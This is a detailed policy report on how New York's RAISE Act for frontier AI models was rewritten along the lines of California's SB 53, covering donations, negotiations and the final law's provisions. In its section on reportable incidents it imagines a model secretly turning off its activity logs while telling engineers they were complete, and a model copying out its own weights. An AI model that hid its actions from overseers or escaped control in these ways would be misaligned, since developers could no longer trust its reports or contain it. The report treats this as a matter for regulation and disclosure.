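The bill's supporters made many of their appeals in public. Mary Rodee, whose teenage son died by suicide in 2021 after an online extortion scam, was one of the parents who asked Hochul to sign the bill with minimal changes. Speaking to WRVO about the technology companies, she asked, "Why do they get to fight safety protocols?" This argument became easier to make as opponents spent more. The parents also made it in their letter of 12 December, which the Tech Oversight Project helped organise, and complained of "an aggressive lobbying campaign" against even the most basic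 requirements.

### Fundraisers for Hochul

Bores also helped raise money for the governor, whose signature he needed. On 3 October, he co-hosted a fundraiser for her re-election campaign at a Manhattan restaurant, according to a New York Times report relayed by the San Francisco Public Press. The guests included well-known AI experts and software engineers, and the event raised nearly $250,000. Bores may have had other reasons to help a governor of his own party, since he announced his run for Congress the same month. Days after the event, Transformer published his complaint that opponents wanted to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money."

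Opponents of the bill raised money for Hochul too. In a later story, also relayed by the San Francisco Public Press, the Times reported that she had travelled to San Francisco to seek donations with the help of Samuels and Ron Conway, a startup investor and major backer of Leading the Future. Dayen wrote in December that Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, and Tech:NYC had both recently held fundraisers for her. These accounts give no dates or totals and don't make clear whether there was one event or several.

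The San Francisco Public Press also wrote that Leading the Future itself had donated to Hochul's campaign. This is probably wrong, because a super PAC cannot give money directly to a candidate (Bragg and Garber, 2026, *Hochul Avoids Campaign Matching Funds — and a Fundraiser Disclosure Rule*). The newspaper may have confused the super PAC with Conway.

Hochul's campaign filings provide a partial check on these reports. LittleSis, a research group that tracks links between wealthy donors and politicians, examined her filings for 12 July 2025 to 11 January 2026. It found at least $270,500 from technology industry donors, including at least $202,000 from donors with ties to AI. It listed ties to OpenAI, Anthropic, the foundation Coefficient Giving and effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and often worry about AI disasters.

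Donors with ties to Coefficient Giving or effective altruism would probably have favoured RAISE, and the $202,000 is not far below what Bores's event reportedly raised. Much of the money LittleSis found may therefore have come from supporters. That would leave little from the San Francisco trip, perhaps because its donors gave less than the publicity suggests or because LittleSis classed some of them under another industry, such as finance. Donors with ties to OpenAI could have been on either side, since its president was funding Leading the Future.

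Hochul raised $5.4 million in roughly the same six months, according to New York Focus, and ended the period with more than $20 million. The technology donations that LittleSis identified were about 5% of what she raised.

The filings can't fill in the missing details about the fundraisers, because they list a host only if the host paid for part of an event, as the betting company FanDuel did. Hochul's office has repeatedly refused requests for documents identifying the hosts, Bragg and Garber reported, even though the state's advisory body on open records considers the information public. If she had joined New York's public matching funds system, her campaign would have had to give a regulator the date, place, hosts and contributions for each event, and reporters could have requested those records. In early 2026 she declined to join, saying the state had better uses for the money. She had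 already signed RAISE by then, so joining might not have revealed the details of the 2025 fundraisers.

Kristin Devoe, a spokesperson for Hochul, told Transformer that donations "have no impact on government decisions" and that the governor judged every bill on its merits.

### The claim that Hochul waited for the money

Dayen's sources made a more serious accusation, suggesting that Hochul had let the bill linger to extract as much as possible from both sides. Dayen didn't name them or explain how they would know. His article appeared just after Hochul had proposed replacing the bill, when people who had worked on it were reportedly "apoplectic" and so more likely to assume a bad motive.

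The timing is consistent with the accusation. Supporters and opponents both raised money for the governor while the bill was pending, and they had more reason to do so before she decided. Berman and Oberfield noted that the Legislature delivered the bill only in December, but that is a weak defence because the governor usually chooses the delivery date.

A better defence is that Albany often works this slowly. Hochul faced the same deadline for nearly every other bill then before her, and she can't have been waiting for donations from rival groups on most of those. She also had a practical reason to wait on this one, because there was no California law for her to copy until Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September. And with $20 million in the bank, she had little need to delay a bill to raise a few hundred thousand more.

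The accusation would need a document, a named witness, or at least a comparison showing that Hochul took longer over RAISE than over similar bills that didn't involve donors to be convincing. The available evidence supports only the narrower point that she accepted fundraising help from both sides while the bill was pending. The money also didn't predict the result in any simple way. The only fundraiser with a reported total was the one Bores co-hosted, and less than ten weeks later Hochul proposed striking out his entire bill.

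## Hochul's rewrite and the ten days of bargaining

Hochul asked for the bill to be sent to her on Monday 8 December 2025, and the next day she sent the sponsors a redline that replaced the whole June text with a near-copy of California's SB 53. For several days neither side seemed willing to compromise. On Friday 19 December they agreed on a text that was still mostly California's but stricter in a few places, and Hochul signed the June bill that day on the promise that it would be amended to match.

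### What the redline proposed

People close to the bill had expected a longer negotiation. In October, Transformer's sources thought that talks would start in earnest within weeks. They considered an outright veto unlikely now that California had SB 53, but they worried that Hochul would weaken the bill. On 8 December, bettors on a prediction market put the chance of enactment at 80%, according to *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*. Even a badly weakened version would have counted as enactment, so the odds gave little indication of which clauses would survive.

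People who had reviewed the redline described it to Transformer and to Dayen. Its main proposals were:

- **Deadlines.** Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours, unless there was an imminent risk of death. They would report harm that had already happened, whereas the June bill also covered evidence that the risk had risen.
- **Penalties.** The maximum fine would be $1 million for any violation, down from the June bill's $10 million and $30 million.
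- **Safety plans.** The "protocol" would become a "framework" describing the company's general approach. Companies would still have to publish it and review it every year.
- **The deployment ban.** This would go. A company would have to publish its test results but could release a model that had failed the tests.
- **Coverage.** The main duties would fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, however much they had spent on computing, and the rule on distilled models would go.

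Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* also listed the duty to report "security incidents" as removed, which is hard to reconcile with the 15-day deadline. Axios' source may have meant only security failures that had not yet hurt anyone, such as the theft of a model's weights.

One of Transformer's sources said of the distillation change, "They just let China off the hook." But the June bill's $100 million threshold already limited how far it applied to Chinese companies.

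The same sources' stronger complaint was that the redline would add very little to existing law. California's SB 53 already required developers to publish plans and report incidents, so a copy would mainly give New York's Attorney General the power to punish them too. Copying another state's privacy law is different, because it gives residents new rights. One source saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it. That goes slightly too far, because a second enforcer would matter if California repealed its law or didn't enforce it.

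### The leaks and the stalemate

The redline reached reporters within two days. Axios credited Transformer with the first story, while City & State credited Dayen's magazine, The American Prospect. By Thursday evening a reporter had seen the document, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025). City & State also obtained a draft. All of these outlets described the redline as closely matching SB 53, so that claim doesn't depend on anonymous sources.

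In Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, a republished City & State report, three people with knowledge of the negotiations said neither side would budge. Legislators had received Hochul's redline as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, with little or no discussion of a compromise. Legislative leaders wouldn't accept a straight copy of California's law, so a veto looked likely if the redline was Hochul's final offer.

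Most of the anonymous sources quoted disliked the redline, and Hochul's office wouldn't discuss the details. "Take it or leave it" is therefore her opponents' interpretation of the offer, which she may have meant as an opening bid. In January, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) said that she had "reportedly threatened" to veto the bill if she couldn't replace its text. City & State's sources had only predicted a veto, based on the two sides' positions.

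The sponsors also argued their case in public. Gounardes wrote on X that New York could lead on AI safety or "cave to the pressure" of technology companies and investors, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. In their letter of 12 December, the parents asked Hochul to sign the June bill unchanged.

By Tuesday 16 December, talks with the governor's office had either resumed or never stopped. Bores told WRVO that they were continuing, and he called California's law a "good first step" for other states to build on. He still defended the deployment ban. He said tobacco companies had been the first to know that cigarettes caused cancer, but denied it and kept selling them. He didn't want an AI company to be able to do the same with a model that had failed the company's own tests.

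According to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025), the two sides agreed on the revised bill on Friday 19 December. News of the signing was out before six that evening. Neither side has said publicly who made the first concession that week or what it got in return.

### What the legislators won back

The agreement kept SB 53 as its base. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* and the sponsors' release described the changes.

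| | Redline, 9 December | Agreement, 19 December |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What triggers a report | An incident that has definitely happened | Also a reasonable belief that one has happened |
| What the safety plan describes | How the company "approaches" risks | How it "handles" them, "in detail" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million for any violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
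| New state office | None reported | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The shorter deadline was probably the most valuable of these. If a company lost control of a model, the state would learn of it in three days instead of two weeks. The trigger also affects how soon the state learns, because a company that must be certain before it reports can spend a long time investigating. Hochul described this clause more narrowly than the sponsors did. In her approval memo, quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, she wrote that the 72 hours would run from the company's "determination" that an incident had occurred, and she didn't mention reasonable belief.

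The small change in the wording on safety plans could make a difference in court. A company can describe its approach to a risk by stating only good intentions, but to describe in detail how it handles the risk, it has to name particular steps. The Attorney General can then check whether the company took them.

The new office went beyond the June bill, which had relied on existing agencies. According to the New York State Senate release, the office would be funded by fees on developers, could make rules, and would publish a yearly report on AI safety. Gounardes told City & State that the office had broader authority than its Californian counterpart.

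The sponsors recovered much less on fines. Davis Wright Tremaine reported that Hochul had preferred a flat $1 million, and she got that amount for first violations. The $3 million fine for repeat violations was three times California's maximum and a tenth of the maximum in the June bill.

Hochul made no concessions on the deployment ban, the test based on computing costs or the rule on distilled models, which would have let the state stop a release or regulate a company with little revenue. The legislators' gains were all improvements to SB 53's approach, in which companies publish their own plans and report what goes wrong.

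Because Hochul had signed one text and promised another, several early accounts confused the two. Davis Wright Tremaine combined the new $1 million and $3 million fines with the June bill's $100 million threshold, and included a yearly outside audit that the sponsors had dropped before the vote. Berman and Oberfield wrote that the law would be enforceable 90 days after the signing, which was true of the June bill but not of the rewrite.

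### What each side could threaten

Hochul's main threat was a veto, which the Legislature had little hope of overriding. The sponsors would then have had to pass RAISE again in 2026 and send it back to the same governor. The threat was believable. In the same two weeks she vetoed a health data privacy bill that organisations had criticised as unworkable, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*.

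SB 53 strengthened Hochul's position. Another Democratic governor had signed it and the companies were preparing to follow it, so her staff didn't need to draft their own law or defend untested wording. The sponsors had to explain why New York needed anything more.

But the legislators could refuse too, since a chapter amendment needed their leaders' consent. The closer Hochul's offer came to copying a law that already bound the same companies, the less the sponsors would lose by rejecting it. If Transformer's source was right that signing the redline had nearly the same effect as vetoing the bill, the veto was a weak threat against that offer. The threat became stronger once Hochul offered 72-hour reporting and a new office, because the sponsors then had something to lose.

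The deadline put pressure on both sides, though accounts of it differed. City & State gave 19 December and Transformer 20 December. Ten days, excluding Sundays, end on 19 December if counted from Monday's request and on 20 December if counted from Tuesday's redline. Dayen thought Hochul had until 31 December to sign or veto, and Andrews wrote that the bill would have died by pocket veto at the end of the year, which the ten-day rule didn't allow. Hochul therefore couldn't safely let the deadline pass, but by sending a complete rewrite so late she left the sponsors little time to argue over it clause by clause.

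Hochul's re-election campaign in 2026 could have pushed her either way. City & State pointed out that unhappy technology billionaires could turn on her next, as they had on Bores. The super PAC Leading the Future had begun advertising against him that week, and one of Transformer's sources said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Bores told Rolling Stone that he saw the campaign against him as "a message to the governor".

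A gut reaction isn't evidence of what Hochul thought, and Bores was a candidate with an interest in portraying the super PAC as a bully. The advertisement came out in the same week as the redline, so it is very unlikely to have prompted the redline by itself. But the super PAC's plans had been public since November, so Hochul had time to take them into account. She also had a reason to avoid a veto, which would have let a rival accuse her of siding with the industry against a bill that polled well.

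### Trump's executive order

On Thursday 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He told the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Secretary to list the most onerous ones within 90 days. States with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money.

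There is little evidence that the order pushed Hochul towards a weaker law. She had issued the redline two days earlier. Trump had said that week that he would sign an order, so her staff could have expected it, but that shows only that it could have influenced them. WRVO reported that she acknowledged the order as part of her decision-making, but the remark it quoted dates from 8 December, before Trump signed the order. In it, she said that it would be "devastating" if Washington stopped states from protecting their citizens.

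Copying California's SB 53 would have given New York little protection from Trump's order. He objected to state laws that burden interstate commerce or force companies to disclose information in breach of the Constitution, and a lawyer could make either argument as easily against SB 53 as against the June bill. After Trump signed the order, Hochul agreed to a stricter text than the one she had proposed.

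The order did affect how the politicians presented the result. On the day of the signing, Hochul wrote on X that the federal government didn't care about protecting people from the harms of AI and that she did. In Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, Bores claimed to have defeated Trump's attempt to stop RAISE. Berman and Oberfield called the signing "an ostensible act of defiance". The order may have helped the sponsors by making a veto more awkward for a Democratic governor, but nobody involved has said that it changed any clause of the bill.

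### Hochul's reasons

Hochul objected in her approval memo that the June bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She described the rewrite, which replaced the whole text, as "certain clarifications". She listed published frameworks with standardised criteria, 72-hour reporting and the new office. She added that a company could explain the limits of what it knew when reporting an incident involving a model that an unaffiliated party had modified. This partly met the complaint of open-model developers.

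Her reason fits the deployment ban fairly well, since lobbyists had been telling her that its wording was too vague, but she could have asked for a definition or let the new office write one. The same reason doesn't explain her other changes, because a threshold of $100 million in computing costs is as specific as one of $500 million in revenue, and a $10 million fine is as specific as a $1 million one.

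Hochul's other public reason explains those changes better. In her signing release, she said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC had made the same case during the talks, pointing out to WRVO that every major technology company operates in both states. With matching laws, companies would have one set of definitions to learn and could spend less time working out which state's rules applied to an incident.

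That is a good argument for using the same terms but a weaker one for using the same limits, because New York's rules could have been stricter without contradicting California's. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline, and a company can withhold a dangerous model without breaking California law. The sponsors had always wanted to treat SB 53 as a minimum. One of Transformer's sources complained that the redline would turn a law that "was always meant to be a floor" into a ceiling.

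Hochul didn't entirely get her unified benchmark, either. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) concluded that the New York law, with its shorter deadline, set another distinct state standard.

### The charge that she yielded to donors

Dayen drew the harsher conclusion that Hochul had "sided with the tech interests" whose representatives had recently held fundraisers for her. Bores also blamed money, telling Fox News that "AI oligarchs" had bought the White House and were now trying to buy statehouses.

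The redline gave the industry most of what it had asked for. Tech:NYC wanted New York to follow California, and days later Hochul proposed almost exactly that. But she may have done so because she found the argument convincing, or because SB 53 was the obvious text to copy. Transformer's sources said the redline went further than Tech:NYC had sought in the talks. If they were right, she wasn't simply adopting Tech:NYC's requests, although other opponents may have asked for more.

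The final agreement does not settle the question either. Hochul might have conceded the 72-hour deadline to avoid a fight with her own party's leaders whether she had yielded to donors or sincerely preferred California's approach.

Documents and dated reports establish that Hochul started from the text the industry favoured, that the leaders refused it, and that she then accepted a stricter version. The refusal probably led to much of the improvement, since she had little reason to amend her own proposal if the leaders would have passed it as it stood. Her motive for choosing SB 53 is much less certain. The known evidence doesn't show when her staff settled on it or who suggested it, and her supporters and critics were all guessing at her reasons from the result.

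The effect of the leaks is uncertain too. They exposed the redline while it could still be changed, and supporters used the coverage to pressure Hochul. But the leaders had also objected privately to a straight copy, and might have won the same concessions without any publicity.

### How each side described the result

The sponsors claimed victory. Gounardes called the signing "an enormous win" and told City & State that "we have passed now the strongest law in the country". Bores said the deal had moved New York beyond SB 53 and proved that California's law was "not the ceiling on AI safety". He also boasted of beating "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill".

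Bores's claim about the ceiling is fair, since the rewrite went further than SB 53 on reporting, fines and oversight. Gounardes's is more doubtful, because California's law took effect a year earlier and protects employees who report dangers, which New York's doesn't. By September 2026 the claim had become more modest. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes the sponsors' laws as the three strongest at state level.

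Tech:NYC was pleased for nearly the opposite reason. In its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), Samuels called the law's alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" and thanked Hochul for her leadership. The sponsors compared the law with SB 53, while Samuels compared it with the June bill, so both could reasonably say they had gained something.

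The Tech Oversight Project also celebrated, although the parents it had organised had asked for the June bill. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, was more reserved. Its director for state engagement, Travis Hall, told Andrews that he applauded both states for taking initial steps, but that their laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line".

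## What the final law kept and lost

Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December 2025, having already agreed with the Legislature on a rewritten text, which lawmakers passed the following March. The rewritten text makes companies publish more about their models than the June bill did, but it gives the state no power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

### How the amendment passed

Bores introduced the amendment in the Assembly on 6 January as A9449. Gounardes introduced the Senate version, S8828, two days later, and the New York State Assembly's *A09449 Summary* lists the two as the same bill. The Senate Rules Committee approved S8828 by 19 votes to 0 on 20 January, according to PRIA's *New York S 8828*, and the full Senate passed it on 28 January. The New York State Senate's session page (2026) gives 58 votes for, one against and two senators excused, which confirms the trackers' figure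 and matches the June margin.

The bill then spent four weeks in the Assembly's Ways and Means Committee before the Assembly passed it on 11 March. PRIA records no tally for that vote, so it is unclear whether the rewrite won more support from Assembly Republicans than the June bill, on which they had split 24 to 22. The Legislature delivered the amendment to Hochul on 20 March, and she signed it a week later.

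### Eight days in March

The June bill's ninety-day delay ended on 19 March 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, gives the same date. The Legislature delivered the amendment one day too late to stop the bill from taking effect.

The amendment, as published by the New York State Senate (2026), does not close the gap. One section moves the June bill's starting date to 1 January 2027, and another makes that change effective "immediately", meaning when Hochul signed on 27 March. No section backdates the change to 19 March. The June bill, with its ban on dangerous releases and its $30 million fines, was therefore in force from 19 March to 27 March.

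The amendment took the June bill out of force on 27 March by moving its starting date to 2027. A company could argue that the new date means the bill was never in force in 2026, but that argument is weak. Courts generally presume that a statute applies only to the future unless its wording shows otherwise, and the drafters could easily have back-dated the change. The bill is formally due to take effect again on 1 January 2027, but the amendment repeals it the same day.

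The practical effect was probably small. A large developer that released a frontier model in those eight days had to have a written protocol and send a redacted copy to the Attorney General and the homeland security division. The amendment doesn't excuse developers that failed to do this, but the Attorney General had little reason to sue under a law that both houses had already voted to replace. If the amendment had failed, the June bill would have stayed in force.

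### The three texts compared

According to Mondaq's summary, the final law has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53 and much of the same language. Its preamble also resembles SB 53's, listing wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI.

| | June bill | SB 53 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | As SB 53 |
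| Harm threshold | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | As SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Protocol with reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Published framework describing the company's approach | Published framework describing "in detail" how the company "handles" risks |
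| Ban on dangerous releases | Yes | No | No |
| Reportable events | Critical harm, and four kinds of warning sign that showed increased risk | Three kinds of actual harm, and a model deceiving its developer | As SB 53 |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
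| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General; the new office can also fine companies that don't register |
| Who receives reports | Attorney General and homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Funding | No provision | No charge on developers | Large developers share the cost |
| Exemptions | Accredited universities doing academic research | None for universities | Accredited New York universities doing academic research; Empire AI |
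| Employees who report dangers | No provision | Protected | No provision |

The final law is stricter than the June bill in one respect, because its lower casualty threshold would cover a biological attack that seriously injured 60 people. But all the victims must come from one incident, and the list of crimes is shorter. The June bill covered almost any serious crime that a model might commit without meaningful human intervention, while the final law covers only cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft. If a model burned down an empty $2 billion factory, the June bill would clearly have applied, because arson is a crime of intent. Under the final law, the Attorney General would have to show that the fire was a cyberattack or that the model had evaded someone's control.

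The final law adds escape from control to the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. The June bill didn't include it, although it did require companies to test for it. The final law also sensibly limits the exception for public information, which doesn't apply if the other source is only another general-purpose AI model. Without that limit, each developer could have excused itself by pointing to a competitor's model.

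The change from computing costs to revenue narrows the law in some ways and broadens it in others. As computing gets cheaper, the June bill would have stopped covering some models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the final law will still cover them. The final law also treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a big enough model, whereas the June bill applied only after it had finished one.

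The final law exempts Empire AI by name, a slightly embarrassing change for the sponsors. The June bill never mentioned Empire AI, despite the trade associations' complaint.

### What replaced the deployment ban

Without the ban, the Attorney General has to show that a company broke a promise, missed a report, failed to publish something or misled people.

The promises could still matter a lot, because a large developer must comply with its framework and the Attorney General can fine it if it doesn't. Suppose a company writes that it will not release a model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon until outside experts have confirmed that its safeguards work. The state can then fine the company if it releases such a model without that confirmation. But if the company writes only that senior staff will consider the test results before each release, it can still release a model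 that tests badly once they have done so. The law requires a framework to explain how the company reviews its tests and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't require the company to hold a model back because of bad results.

A company can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. It could therefore loosen a safeguard and release a model before telling the public. The June bill set no deadline for publishing changes and required no justification, but it limited how far a company could loosen its protocol, because the protections had to remain reasonable.

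The Attorney General also lost her express power to ask a court to order a company to stop violating the law. The final law provides only for fines, but it doesn't affect remedies under other laws, so she may still be able to seek such an order under one of them.

The final law reduced a ban on releases to a registration rule. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the new office's costs. A privately held company must tell the state who owns 5% or more of it, or has in the past five years. A company that doesn't register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company the rule covers. The penalty clause also refers to a "large frontier model", which the law doesn't define. A judge would probably see what the drafters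 meant, but a company's lawyers could exploit the error.

### Who can see what

The final law gives the public more information about a model's tests than the June bill would have. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk, the results and how much outsiders were involved. The June bill would have required companies to keep a record of their results, but not to publish it.

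The Attorney General loses the right to see a nearly unredacted safety plan on request, and companies no longer have to keep detailed records of their tests. A company must explain its redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years, but the Attorney General has no explicit right to demand it. She might have to sue first and ask for it in court. The new office can partly fix this by making rules that require companies to submit their frameworks.

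The final law also requires large developers to send the office a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The June bill didn't include this requirement, which matters because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before selling it. But the final law dropped the June bill's ban on internal use that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and only requires companies to assess and manage the risk.

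The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. From 2028, the office will publish a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents. Because there are only a handful of large developers, the office may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous.

The final law broadened the ban on false statements, though neither the sponsors nor their critics said much about the change. The June bill prohibited a company from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in or about the documents it had to produce. The final law covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from the developer's frontier models, so it could apply to an interview or a conference speech. The Attorney General no longer has to prove that the company knew the statement was false, but the company has a defence if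 it spoke in good faith and the statement was reasonable.

### Whether companies report only after harm

The San Francisco Public Press reported that, after the rewrite, companies would have to report an incident only once harm had occurred. That is true of three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the final law:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
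- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.

If someone stole a model's weights and one person was injured as a result, the developer would have to report the incident, even though the harm was not a catastrophe.

The remaining kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, requires no harm. Suppose a developer's engineers use a frontier model to maintain the company's servers and discover that it has been turning off its activity logs and reporting that they were complete. If the model was capable enough for this to raise the risk of a catastrophe, the company would have 72 hours to tell the state, even if the engineers caught it before it did any damage.

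The exception for tests designed to provoke deception is reasonable, since companies would otherwise have a reason to stop running them. But it doesn't cover other tests, so a company that found unexpected deception during a test of programming skill, for example, would have to report it. A company doesn't have to report a model for deceiving a customer, because the law covers only deception of the developer.

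In the statute, the condition about materially increased risk applies only to the clause on deception. Mondaq's list of the ways a catastrophe could happen also applies it to a model's escape from control.

The newspaper was therefore wrong about deception but right about most of what the June bill had added. Companies no longer have to report a theft, a leak, a failed safeguard or a model acting autonomously just because it shows that the danger has grown. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger covers such events only if they already meet one of the four definitions. The new office can consider further reporting requirements and might try to restore some of these warning signs by rule, but a company could argue that the Legislature had defined the reportable incidents and that the office had no authority to add to them.

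The law lets members of the public report incidents to the office, and an employee could do the same. But it doesn't protect employees from being fired for reporting, so they would have to rely on New York's general labor law.

### Stolen weights, with nobody hurt

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a company's most capable model. A week later, the company knows about the theft, but nobody has been harmed.

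Under the June bill, the company would have had to report the theft to the Attorney General and the homeland security division within 72 hours if the theft provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The theft of a highly capable model would usually meet that test, because a thief can remove the safeguards and the company can't switch off the copy.

Under SB 53 and the final law, the company would not have to report the theft, even if it knew that the thief belonged to a group that had threatened to use the model in an attack. Once somebody was injured, it would have 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. Those deadlines run from when the company concludes, or in New York has good reason to believe, that a reportable incident has happened. If the stolen copy is running on someone else's computers, the company may never connect it to the injury.

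New York could still fine the company if the thief got in because the company had neglected a precaution in its framework, which has to explain how it protects unreleased weights. But the state would first have to find out about the theft. A company might also have to report the theft if the model had copied out its own weights, since it would probably have had to deceive its developer to do so.

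This is the worst result of copying California's definitions. The state would be most useful between the theft and the attack, when it could warn possible targets or help recover the weights, but the final law gives it no right to know about the theft during that time.

### A laboratory with no revenue

Under the June bill, a research company with no products that spent $150 million on a model's final training run, using more than 10^26 operations, would have been a large developer with the same duties as Google, including the ban on dangerous releases. If it had instead spent $60 million of that on failed experiments and only $90 million on the final run, the model would not have counted as a frontier model, and the bill would not have applied.

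Under SB 53 and the final law, the laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it doesn't have to write a framework. It still has a few duties, such as reporting incidents, but New York can't fine it for neglecting them.

The law's incident reporting applies to big and small companies. Axios reported that it would cover "both big and small models", but the law excludes any model below the computing threshold, whoever made it.

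The revenue test includes the revenue of companies that control the developer or are under common control with it, so a large technology company can't avoid the law by moving its research into a subsidiary with no sales. It excludes the revenue of minority investors that don't control the developer. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that had no revenue in 2026 and made $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until 2028.

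California's lawmakers acknowledged this gap in their findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They wrote that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. New York's lawmakers adapted several of California's findings but left that one out, although their own June bill had covered such companies.

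### A repeat violation at $500 million in revenue

A company with exactly $500 million in revenue would not face New York's fines, because the law applies to revenue "in excess of" that amount. The maximum fines for a second violation are shown below for a company earning slightly more than $500 million and one earning $20 billion. The June bill's figures assume that each company had also spent enough on computing to be covered.

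| | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June bill | $30 million | 6% | 0.15% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| Final law | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |

The June bill's $30 million fine would have hurt the smaller company, taking about three weeks' revenue. The final law's $3 million fine is about two days' revenue, which probably wouldn't persuade the company to delay a valuable product for three months of testing. Bores said the law was meant to remove the temptation to avoid such delays. Neither fine would matter much financially to the larger company, for which the more important change was the removal of the Attorney General's express power to seek a court order.

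These maximums apply to each violation, but the law doesn't explain how to count violations. If a company released five models without the required reports, the Attorney General could presumably treat that as five violations, but it is less clear whether a report ten days late is one violation or ten. The counting method could matter more than the difference between $1 million and $3 million. Publicity may deter a company more than the fine, since a lawsuit accusing it of ignoring its own safety plan would worry customers and investors.

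### How badly the rewrite weakened the bill

Critics called the final law watered down or defanged, and they were largely right about its power to prevent a disaster. The final law dropped the ban on dangerous releases, the state's express right to seek a court order, and the requirement to report thefts and near misses. It also cut the maximum fine by 90%.

But the final law still has substance, and SB 53 was not simply the industry's text. The California Legislature's analysis names the Secure AI Project and Encode among the bill's sponsors. Safety advocates evidently thought a law based on published plans and incident reports was worth having, even if some had hoped for more from New York.

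The rewrite also lets the new office change how the law works without another act of the Legislature. The office can write rules on reporting and publication, and its yearly report must include any changes to the law that it recommends. It can also let companies follow a federal standard for reporting incidents if that standard is at least roughly as strict. A company that chose this option and then broke the federal standard would also break New York's law. None of these powers lets the office ban a model, so it can't restore the main provision that the bill lost.

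### The claim to the strongest law

On the day of the signing, Gounardes said that New York had passed the strongest law in the country. In a release that the New York State Senate published that day, he and Bores called it "nation-leading". They still described the companies' plans as "safety and security protocols", the term from the text that Hochul had just agreed to replace.

If he meant the text Hochul signed, he was very nearly right. In December 2025, the June bill was New York law, though it was not yet in force and Gounardes had already agreed to replace it. It was tougher than SB 53 on model releases, reporting and fines. Its clearest weakness was that it lacked SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

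The claim is harder to defend for the rewrite. New York would get faster reports, higher fines for repeat violations, a register of owners and an office with wider powers to make rules. California had the employee protections and an earlier start. Those protections matter because a state that relies on companies to report their own problems needs some way to learn about the ones they hide, and employees are more likely to speak up if they are protected.

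By October 2026, the claim had become even weaker. SB 53 has applied since January, while New York does not yet require a framework, a report or a fee from large developers. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, and the sponsors now say only that New York's law is one of the three strongest.

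## The super PAC fight over the sponsor's run for Congress

Bores entered the race for Congress in October 2025, two months before Hochul decided on his bill. He sought the Manhattan seat of Jerry Nadler, a Democrat retiring after 34 years. The district is so heavily Democratic that the party's primary on 23 June 2026 would in effect choose Nadler's successor. Leading the Future, the super PAC network, spent about $8 million against Bores. Other super PACs spent more than twice as much to help him, but he lost to Micah Lasher, an assemblyman who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

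### Who paid for Leading the Future

The network existed shortly before its founders announced it. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) reported the launch on 25 August 2025, and Fortune covered it the next day. But the network's first filing with the Federal Election Commission, Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), covers the period from 15 August. The network received its first donations, worth $25.1 million, on 22 August.

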